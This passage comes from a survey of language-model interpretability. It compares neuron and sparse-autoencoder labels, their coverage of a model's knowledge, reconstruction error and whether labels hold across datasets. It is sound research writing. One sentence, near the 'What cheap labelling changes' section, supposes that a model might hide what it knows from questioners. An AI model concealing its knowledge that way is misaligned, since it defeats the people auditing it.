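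The three directions for coffee, football and tax law in the first section show how this can happen. They lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and adding positive amounts of them can produce any point in it. If another run finds three directions in the same plane but rotated by 60 degrees, those can also produce any point in it. But each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old ones, so none of them counts as a recurrence under the 0.7 rule. The entry labelled "coffee" in the first run then has no counterpart in the second, although both runs found the same plane.

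Even when features from sparse autoencoders trained with different seeds match well, the same label might not fit both. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends checking that matched features have the same effect on the output as well as similar directions. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this stricter test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. It is not yet known whether features that pass would get the same label in both autoencoders, because the images lack detailed enough annotations of parts and textures.

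Finally, a feature may stop firing when somebody rewords the text. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, studied dictionaries for GPT-2 that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. Rare features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase 64.5% of the time on average with k = 32, and 49.7% with k = 128. The rate is lower with the larger k because the extra places go to features with lower scores, and many of these score about the same, so a small change in wording reorders them. Common features were much more stable. Some rare features may legitimately track wording that the paraphrase removes, but a label that names only the meaning would then be wrong.

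### Neurons inside the dictionaries

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many of the recurring entries closely matched a single neuron, in both the direction that activates it and the direction it writes. The share that did so fell as the dictionary grew, from 78% in the dictionary with 32,000 entries to 48% in the largest. Across 13 public transcoders, such entries were often a small part of the dictionary but accounted for about half of all activations in late layers.

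The other entries looked more arbitrary. In one kind of transcoder, their encoder directions still had a median cosine similarity of 0.48 with their random starting values, while those of the neuron-like entries had moved almost completely away from theirs. The largest dictionary's 22,000 recurring entries are also close in number to the 20,480 units that a researcher could have labelled without training anything, if we count each neuron's positive and negative activations in the layer separately.

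The other entries can still be useful. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it activated three polysemantic neurons in the layer the researchers examined, and none specific to red. The transcoder combined between two and four neurons into cleaner entries for "red". Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far such entries reflect the model's own representation. Korznikov and colleagues' random dictionaries raised the same doubt.

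Theory gives a reason to expect readable neurons. Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026), in *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, trained networks on regression problems whose data fell into clusters. Individual neurons specialised, and a substantial fraction of these fired mainly on a single cluster. The paper also proves that specialising lets such networks learn from less data than methods that look for one set of directions for all inputs. These networks are very different from language models, but the result offers a reason why training might separate concepts instead of mixing them.

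In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is likely in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. Her reasons are that the residual stream needs compression more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, neurons are good units to label inside MLP blocks, but dictionaries are still needed between them.

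### Goodfire's case for neurons

The strongest claims come from Goodfire, an interpretability company. It has a commercial interest in showing that networks are readable, though not obviously in preferring neurons. Its earlier system, described in *understanding and steering llama 3*, used dictionary features to read and control a Llama model.

Neurons in current models can have strongly negative as well as strongly positive activations, and the two signs often respond to different things. In his October 2026 essay, Cammarata therefore counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. His team does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The numbers come from preliminary audits, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

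Cammarata thinks earlier researchers misread neurons that had started with a single meaning and extended it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final version would find two unrelated triggers. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization. He also retrained InceptionV1, the source of many classic polysemantic neurons, with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and data. In its last layer, where almost no neurons had been easy to interpret, 99–100% now were. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger version had several for different kinds of car, but they didn't mix unrelated things.

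Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, published the more technical companion in November. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where each layer has many MLP blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. They tested whether neurons are sparse, whether each neuron has few roles, and whether a description can predict its behaviour.

Making expert-neuron activations sparse by setting the weakest 92.2% to zero every time the model ran raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd, so a label that fits those activations covers most of that influence, even if it is wrong about the weak activations in between.

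One method finds a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons make it fire and which later ones use its output, then grouping the occasions with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one whose causal effect was much larger than the others'. The method could reveal that two topics share one computation, or that one topic involves two computations, which a list of top-activating examples would not show.

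AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a judge could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. A description that is much too broad can easily pass this test, as it can other tests against random text.

Two other results are harder to explain by easy comparisons. The researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, relative to the most that the method could have repaired. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. But a passage can activate a neuron strongly without revealing its other triggers, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

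### Labelling what a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by looking at outputs. The vector w that a neuron writes to the residual stream is fixed, so w can have a label even if the neuron fires on many kinds of text.

They read w with a tool called the J-lens. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes how it works. A researcher slightly changes the residual stream at one layer and measures how the final layer changes. Averaging this over many prompts and positions gives a matrix J for the starting layer, and then

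output score of token t = uₜ · (Jw)

Here uₜ is token t's output vector. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the same vector in a simpler calculation that skips the later layers, while J includes the average effect of those layers.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it makes the model more likely to output "John", though judged by its inputs alone the neuron is clearly polysemantic. The automatic label that Choi and colleagues' system gave it doesn't mention "John".

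In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This finding concerns only what neurons contribute, so a neuron could still fire on very different texts. The John neuron, for example, would not count as contributing two unrelated concepts at once, but anyone using it to detect discussions of the Bible would get false alarms from texts about passwords.

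Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They tested this partly by moving a neuron's output to another layer. Earlier researchers had worried that each layer represented concepts in its own way, in which case a label for an output vector would be valid only at the layer where the neuron writes it. If Shone and Dunlap are right, one label can hold for much of the model.

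Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen by their descriptions and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods.

### Replies

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Of these, 17 are dense, meaning they have no separate experts. For each model, the study allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and found how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

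| Dense family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed grew about 20-fold. Whether larger models seem to be becoming cleaner therefore depends on whether one reports the share or the count. The count is more relevant to somebody who wants to read everything that matters on one token, and 286,000 labels is too many to read.

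Goodfire's figure also depends on how neurons are counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all active neurons together, including the shared expert's, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the 2.9% rise in loss.

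The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, since each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering program sorted the tokens as when the router did. The study hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

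None of this refutes Cammarata's 90% claim, because a model could need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token even if each neuron had one clear job. The reply's title overstates its evidence, which is about sparsity, not meaning. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

testingthewaters (2026) raises another objection in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asking which prompts and documents Goodfire used, because an account of a model is most valuable where the model's behaviour is unfamiliar. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns the model must learn within the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to get round safety training. It gives no measurements, so we don't know whether neurons would look worse on such text. But a neuron could easily have one role in news articles and encyclopedias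 and another in gibberish, which a sample without gibberish wouldn't show.

Whether a neuron is judged to respond to a concept depends on both the inputs tested and the rule for turning activations into a verdict. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes this explicit for models of computer code. It compares a neuron's activations when a construct plays its normal role and when the same token appears in another role, and it also measures the neuron on ordinary code. For example, a neuron labelled "loops" should respond to the word "for" when it starts a loop, but not when it appears in a comment.

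Other researchers still find polysemantic neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that, in several language models and datasets, even the neurons most strongly associated with one concept also respond to others. Different concepts tended to produce different ranges of activation, with little overlap, so a neuron might need one label for moderate activations and another for strong ones. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, gave more complete and more interpretable explanations of AlexNet than neurons did. AlexNet is an old image model, though, and Cammarata's results suggest that architecture matters a great deal.

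### What counts as one thing

Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and the steam engines of the period. Suppose it fires 100 times in a sample, with these invented strengths:

| Text | Times it fires | Strength each time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 60 | 10 | 600 |
| Other voyages | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| Steam engines | 10 | 2 | 20 |

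If we count every firing equally, the Titanic accounts for 60% of the neuron's activity. If we weight firings by strength, it accounts for 600 ÷ 710, or about 85%. If we ignore activations below 5, it accounts for 100%. The broader label "sea voyages" covers 90% of firings with no threshold. An auditor who requires 80% for "one main job" would fail the neuron under the first rule and pass it under the other three.

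Cammarata writes that the share of neurons with one job varies with the threshold for weak activations and with "what you view as 'one thing'", such as whether closely related idioms in two languages belong together. When he considered only strong activations in smaller samples he had examined more closely, about 97% of neurons weren't arbitrary mixtures. He included a single score because early readers wanted a rough number, but he doesn't think much in interpretability depends on one.

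Tigges and colleagues agree that whether a neuron is monosemantic or polysemantic can depend on what a person accepts as a single concept. They try to avoid the problem by studying a neuron's computational roles, but somebody still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. Someone judging by meaning would count two concepts, while someone who noticed that both words end in "ado" might count one. Only further tests could show whether the neuron responds to the spelling.

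Definitions don't remove this choice either. Barez and colleagues' definition requires two "distinct" concepts and "large" activations, but readers must decide what counts as distinct or large. Shone and Dunlap's 1% figure also depends on which concepts they regard as unrelated.

The gap between Cammarata's 90% and Bricken and colleagues' median score of 0 therefore doesn't mean that neurons have improved by that much. Bricken's annotator graded every range of activation in a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while Cammarata audited a far larger model and gave most weight to strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski made a fairer comparison by running the same automatic test on neurons and transcoder entries from the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The test measures how distinctive the texts that activate each unit are. Neurons did about as well as transcoder entries on the strongest activations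 but noticeably worse across the full range.

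## How much of a model's knowledge labels can cover

A dictionary can have an accurate label on every feature and still miss most of what a model knows. To measure how much it misses, researchers can list things the model has been shown to know and look for a feature for each one. They can also replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how much worse the model performs. Neither method accounts for the difference between knowing a set of concepts and knowing how they are related.

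### The missing boroughs of London

The best-known search of this kind comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The researchers trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

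Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. In the largest dictionary, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

To look for a concept, researchers gave Sonnet a phrase ending in it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each feature, and a person judged whether any label singled out the concept or some part of it. A label that described mid-20th-century physicists, "especially" Feynman, would just pass, but it would fail with "such as" in place of "especially".

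The 60% therefore depends on the labels as well as the features. A borough's feature might have been missed because it ranked sixth or because its label was too vague to pass. But the test also counted features that covered only part of a concept, which made it more lenient.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the dictionary's output. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could identify by combining a feature for large cities that aren't capitals with one for places in New York state. So 60% is better read as the share of boroughs that have their own recognisably labelled feature, and the dictionary may be able to represent more of them.

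A feature labeled with a concept may cover only part of that concept. Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet pick out text about a concept and then checked whether the matching feature fired on it. They found some evidence that several features together represent a broad topic such as brain science, so that the feature with that label covers only part of the topic. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the opposite concern about the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, which was named after its strongest examples but is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge.

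### How large a dictionary would need to be

Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often people wrote about it. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose words with few other meanings and counted them in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. Nearly all the frequently mentioned elements had a feature, while the rarely mentioned ones did not. The counts are approximate because a search for "lead" also finds the verb.

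For each dictionary, the researchers found the frequency at which a concept became more likely than not to have a feature. It was always slightly below

1 ÷ number of live features

A live feature is one that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. The others are called dead, and the larger dictionaries had many of them.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Frequency needed for an even chance of a feature |
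|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | about once in 1 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | about once in 3 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | about once in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many features as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so by this rule it covered concepts only about 11 times rarer. Some of the features counted as dead may fire only rarely. A feature that fires once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

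The same rule gives an estimate for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens:

1 ÷ (1 ÷ 1,000,000,000) = 1 billion live features

That is about 85 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If only 35% of features stayed alive, as in that dictionary, a new dictionary would need about 2.9 billion features in total. The concept would still have only about a 50% chance of getting its own feature.

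The compute needed would grow faster than the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues expect the amount of training data to rise in proportion to the number of features, and the compute depends on the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. A dictionary 85 times larger would then need 85 × 85, or roughly 7,000, times the compute. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the sizes they tested, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude, and a more efficient training method could reduce it. But they thought that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more compute than training the model had.

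A model could plausibly have a billion features. Olah (2024) notes in *The Dark Matter of Neural Networks?* that a 13-million-feature dictionary had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred businesses, streets and parks, the model may have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or 1.3 billion. Olah also suggests that models may have very rare features for passages they have memorised. He calls features that are too rare to find "dark matter", and thinks they could be the vast majority.

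Most features and most of the model's everyday activity are not the same thing, though. In many collections, the nth most common item appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one, a pattern called Zipf's law. Templeton and colleagues speculate that it may lie behind their result. Suppose that a model knows N concepts, that they follow Zipf's law exactly, and that a dictionary has features for the A most common ones. The share of all mentions that the dictionary covers is then approximately

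(ln A + 0.58) ÷ (ln N + 0.58)

With 11.7 million features and a billion concepts, this gives 16.9 ÷ 21.3, so the dictionary would cover about 1% of the concepts but about 79% of their mentions. Such a dictionary could work well for identifying the concepts a model usually represents, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether the model has learned about an obscure poison.

More recent evidence supports the link with frequency. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) propose that models have a fixed stock of basic features and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. If so, small dictionaries should share many features with all larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both. The researchers found both patterns in two large embedding models,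 which turn texts into vectors. They also found that large enough dictionaries recover general features along with their more specific versions, which is more hopeful than the usual account of feature splitting. But their largest dictionary had 131,072 features, 1/256 as many as Anthropic's largest, so their results don't show that the pattern continues to a billion features.

The theory also bears on whether a dictionary's training text or the model's determines the features. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell, because their dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's. If the dictionary's text matters, as the comparison between datasets suggests, researchers could cover more of a subject by training a dictionary on text about it.

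### Reconstruction error

No label describes the reconstruction error, which is the difference between an activation and the dictionary's approximation of it. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so the error may have accounted for up to 35%. Variance doesn't reliably measure importance, though, because a small part of an activation may affect the model's output more than a large one.

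A more direct test replaces x with x̂ while the model runs and measures the increase in its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. The result can look good or bad depending on how one reports it. Suppose that a model's loss depends on its training compute C as follows (the numbers are invented):

loss = 1.5 + 0.5 × (C ÷ C₀)^−0.15

C₀ is the compute that the model actually received, so its loss is 2.0. A model trained with a tenth as much would have a loss of 2.21. Now suppose that inserting the dictionary also raises the loss to 2.21, and that setting the activation to zero raises it to 10. A common measure, the share of loss recovered, gives

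(10 − 2.21) ÷ (10 − 2.0) ≈ 97%

The dictionary makes the model perform no better than one trained with a tenth of the compute, even though it seems nearly perfect on this measure.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. With the dictionary's reconstruction inserted, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best dictionaries he knew of usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That estimate was for one dictionary in one layer, and tracing a computation through several layers would require inserting more. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that converting performance into compute is difficult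 because it's hard to find the right curve for a given model.

The increase in loss shows that dictionaries leave out something the model uses, but we can't convert that increase into a percentage of concepts missed. A tenth of the compute doesn't correspond to a tenth of the knowledge, since on the invented curve a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by only about 10%. Some of the damage may come from distortion in x̂ instead of missing concepts. The increase can also understate how much is missing. Bushnaq points out that a dictionary with only half of a model's features, or even 10%, might still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

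*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for this error, whereas Olah uses it for rare features. The two may overlap, since a missing feature leaves an error whenever the model uses it. But Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same passages as smaller ones. If the error came only from rare concepts that a small dictionary had no room for, we might expect a larger one to reduce the error on more of those passages. They also found that a simple linear calculation from the original activation could predict about half of the error.

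Measurements on newer models are hard to compare with these because researchers have changed both the units they study and the tests they use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used dictionary features to trace computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and judged that they had gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Using neurons as the units avoids reconstruction error inside MLP blocks, because a block's output is exactly the sum of what its neurons write. Neurons used to seem a poor choice because too many of them were active at once, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that they are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. Ignoring the weaker neurons to shorten the list brings the error back. When Tigges and colleagues did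 this, the loss rose by 2.9%. On the invented curve, a rise of that size, from 2.0 to 2.058, would be equivalent to losing about half of the training compute. The real curve for their model may be quite different, but a small percentage change in loss isn't necessarily a small loss of ability.

Neurons also differ from the features that dictionaries find in the residual stream. Templeton and colleagues took a random sample of features from their smallest dictionary and, for 82% of them, found no neuron in any earlier layer whose activations correlated above 0.3 with the feature's. Someone with a label for every neuron would therefore still have to combine many of those labels to express most of the concepts in that dictionary.

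### Features that aren't single directions

A dictionary assumes that each thing worth labelling lies along one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that some language models store the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, day k has the position

(cos(360° × k ÷ 7), sin(360° × k ÷ 7))

A model can represent the days of the week as a circle and compute the day after tomorrow by moving two-sevenths of the way round, or about 103 degrees. A dictionary of features might give each day its own entry, labelled "Monday" to "Sunday". All seven labels would be accurate, but nobody could learn from them that the days form a circle or that the model uses the circle to count.

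Olah argues in *What is a Linear Representation?* that many-dimensional features needn't undermine the usual methods. For him, the most important properties are that features can be added together and that a feature's strength corresponds to its length. Both can hold for features arranged in a circle, such as the days of the week, and a researcher can test or label the direction of any point on the circle. But a circle has infinitely many points, so there is no natural total to compare with the number of labelled directions. If a model placed midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, that point would have its own direction too.

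Even ordinary concepts can be hard to count. Suppose a model represents an elephant as a sum of attributes such as "large", "grey" and "mammal", and later layers respond both to the individual attributes and to the whole combination. A dictionary of only attributes or only animals would leave out something those layers respond to. A dictionary of both could cover everything, but it would account for the same part of the activation twice.

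Templeton and colleagues believe that training often spreads a feature across several layers because it makes little difference which layers compute it. They chose to study the residual stream partly because it adds up the results of all the earlier layers, but their dictionary still couldn't properly describe a feature that the model only finishes computing in a later layer.

### Concepts without facts

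Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error and a correct label for every concept in the model wouldn't list what the model knows. The labels "Paris", "France" and "capital city" fit a model that knows that Paris is the capital of France, but they would also fit a model that had never learned this. The labels may also fail to distinguish between texts with different meanings, since "France moved its capital to Paris" and "France moved its capital from Paris" could activate the same three features.

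*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms a feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. It understands the state of the world when it learns factual connections between features and tracks changes. It has principled understanding when it replaces memorised facts with a compact method that produces them. Feature labels mainly describe conceptual understanding.

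The factual connections between features are in the model's weights. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) gives an idealised example in which an MLP block receives features for "Michael" and "Jordan", combines them into one for the person, and then adds associated features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". A reader can label every feature in this example, but the knowledge that Jordan played for the Bulls is in the link from the feature for Jordan to the one for "Chicago Bulls player". That link exists even when the model is processing text about cookery and none of these features is active.

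Listing the links between features is a much larger job than listing the features. With 11.7 million live features, there are about 137 trillion ordered pairs. Nearly all of them will have no interesting connection, but somebody has to find the ones that do and then work out what each connection means. A strong link from "Paris" to "France" could exist because Paris is the capital, because it is in France, or because the words often appear together.

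Researchers can recover some links by studying the model on a particular prompt. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The model needs to work out the state before it can answer "Sacramento". For prompts like this, they estimated how much each active feature contributed to the answer, and found features for some of the expected intermediate steps. This is much closer to reading a fact than looking up "Sacramento" in a dictionary. But the method covers one question at a time, and the researchers already knew the answer.

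In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that interpretability should aim at propositions, which are complete claims that can be true or false, and at the attitudes a system takes to them. We often explain people's actions this way, as when we say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry. The concepts "rain", "umbrella" and "dry" would not be enough to explain what she did. Chalmers proposes a goal he calls thought logging, which is to keep a running record of all the relevant attitudes in an AI system.

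The model's attitude to a claim matters because a model can represent a claim without treating it as true. If someone asks for a story in which Lyon is the capital of France, the model must represent that claim while still treating Paris as the real capital. Even a label containing the whole sentence "Lyon is the capital of France" would be misleading unless it also indicated that the claim was part of a story.

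One objection to Chalmers's proposal is that language models may not have beliefs or desires at all. That would affect what the entries in the log mean, but a list of concepts still wouldn't be enough, because we would want to know which claims a model relies on when it answers. A more practical difficulty is that a model's knowledge has no definite size. A model that can compare numbers can work out that 4,312 is greater than 17, and it can do the same for endless pairs that weren't in its training data, so nobody could write down every such claim. A log of the claims a model uses on a given occasion would be finite, and so more realistic than a catalogue of everything the model knows.

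The sentences for such a log will probably have to come from something other than a dictionary. For instance, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole activation in ordinary language, which can at least express a relation.

### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap found that models usually don't store each fact in its own neuron, which makes labelling neurons a less efficient way to list facts. They generally had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, because it could recall the fact through several paths. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that facts are spread out but still readable.

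This suggests that the neurons a model uses to recall a fact have a recognisable connection to it. An auditor studying how a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France, for example, could expect to find neurons with relevant labels.

Working from labels to facts is much harder. Shone and Dunlap began with facts they knew, so they could recognise related concepts. Someone who began with the labels would have to work out which neurons belong together and what claim they support. For example, a label for the "John" neuron would fit the facts about the password-cracking program and the Gospel without stating them.

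*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports seemingly different results for Qwen2.5-7B. The study looked for neurons that fired consistently on the last token of a name across many prompts, and called them entity cells. Suppressing an entity cell stopped the model from recalling facts about the person or place named. When the researchers activated the cell at a placeholder word, the model could answer questions about the person or place whose name was missing, and for many names one neuron was enough.

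The two results may be compatible, because recognising who a question is about could depend on a single neuron while recalling a particular fact about that person involves many. The studies also used different models and interventions, so we shouldn't expect their neuron counts to match. Either way, an entity cell doesn't make facts easier to read from labels. A cell correctly labelled "Paris" might give access to everything the model has stored about the city, but the label would contain none of those facts.

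### What cheap labelling changes

Optimists reply that labour was the main obstacle and has now gone. Labelling by hand would have taken centuries, but at the prices Paulo and colleagues reported, a language model could label a billion live features for about $200,000 and test the labels for about $6 million. Cammarata goes further and argues that, by having AI agents run the experiments, researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

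This reply is largely right about labour. A large AI company could easily afford millions of dollars, and prices are likely to fall. Some of the remaining costs are for computing, because researchers must train a dictionary containing a billion live features before they can label them. Cheaper labels would not reduce the roughly 7,000-fold increase in compute.

Labeling rare features also takes a lot of text. If a feature fires once in a billion tokens, collecting the 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues' explainer needs takes about 40 billion tokens. One pass can collect passages for every feature, so a large company could afford it, but most studies use far less text. Turner, Jermyn and Batson searched about 20 million tokens for text about the Golden Gate Bridge and didn't find enough to test the bridge's feature. Methods that generate labels from a model's weights avoid the search, but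 researchers would still need examples to check when the feature fires in ordinary text.

Cheaper labels also don't reduce the reconstruction error, because an explainer can only describe the features it receives. Agents might do more about the missing links by tracing which features or neurons produce an answer, changing them, and writing down the fact that the connections seem to support. This would take far more experiments than describing individual neurons, and the results would be sentences about groups of neurons rather than labels on single features.

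Until dictionaries are much more complete, failing to find a feature for something is weak evidence that the model doesn't know about it. A search for a London borough in Anthropic's largest dictionary had about a 40% chance of finding nothing, even though Sonnet could name every borough. The chance could be much higher for a rare chemical or an obscure software flaw. Asking the model is a better way to find out whether it knows about a borough, but it might refuse to answer questions about the chemical or the flaw, or hide what it knows. A complete set of labels would be most valuable in those cases.

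## Whether a label holds in other languages and datasets

A label such as "Olympic athletes" doesn't specify a language or source, so readers will expect the feature to fire on Olympic athletes in a Serbian newspaper too. But the explainer that wrote the label saw only a few dozen passages from one body of text. Every label is therefore a prediction about text the explainer never saw. Detection tests on passages from the original source can't check this prediction. Training doesn't guarantee it either, because, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction objective doesn't determine how its features behave outside the training data.

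### One unit of BERT in several datasets

The classic demonstration is from 2021. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an early language model that turns each sentence into an activation with 768 entries. They called the entries neurons, although they belong to the final layer's output and not to an MLP block. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model and read the ten from each source that most strongly activated a given entry. For entry 221, the sentences had clear patterns:

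| Source | What the top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | Somebody takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had seen only the Quora sentences would probably have written the label "questions about songs", and might never have discovered the mistake by reading more of Quora.

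To find out how common this was, two researchers annotated each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it contained top-activating examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single entries, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a single entry had 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three reasons. First, each source occupies its own region of the activation space, so the top sentences from different sources come from different regions. Second, similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to share a topic or format. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as single entries. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction,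 and another found 1.6.

They also found some directions that kept their meaning. For 915 common tokens, they checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent as an entry's activation rose. Between 23% and 30% of entry-token pairs passed this test in a single source, and 1.9% passed in all four. By chance, about 1.7% would pass in one source and almost none in all four.

Pooling the sources wouldn't have solved the problem. In 62% of comparisons between two sources, the ranges of their ten highest activations didn't overlap, so the top ten of the combined text would all have come from one source. An explainer needs examples from each source separately.

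Labels for sparse autoencoders have a related problem. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features on two general collections of text, on Wikipedia and on computer code. For the small model Pythia-160M, the average detection score hardly changed, ranging from 0.655 to 0.688. The scores of individual features changed much more. The researchers measured this with

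ICC = variance between features ÷ (variance between features + variance within features)

An ICC of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score from one source to the next. The values were 0.15 for Pythia and 0.41 for Apertus-8B, and the researchers regard anything below 0.5 as poor. Drawing new examples from the same source also gave low values, 0.18 and 0.07, so a single feature's score is a noisy measurement. The result is therefore only weak evidence that features change meaning between sources, though some may be specific to one kind of text.

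Published labels can also describe features poorly in a specialised task. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* examined features selected because they were informative when a model judged summaries.

In this 2026 paper, only 11% of the published labels for one model and 13% for another matched the criteria for a good summary, and the largest recognisable group of labels was about numbers. Some of the features with number labels may help the model write a numerical score instead of assessing the text. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence that labels can hold on other datasets. It sorted features into categories for agency, events and the world, based on how they responded to stories. A classifier given only the features' existing labels, which were written from other datasets, predicted these categories better than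 chance.

### The same sentence in four forms

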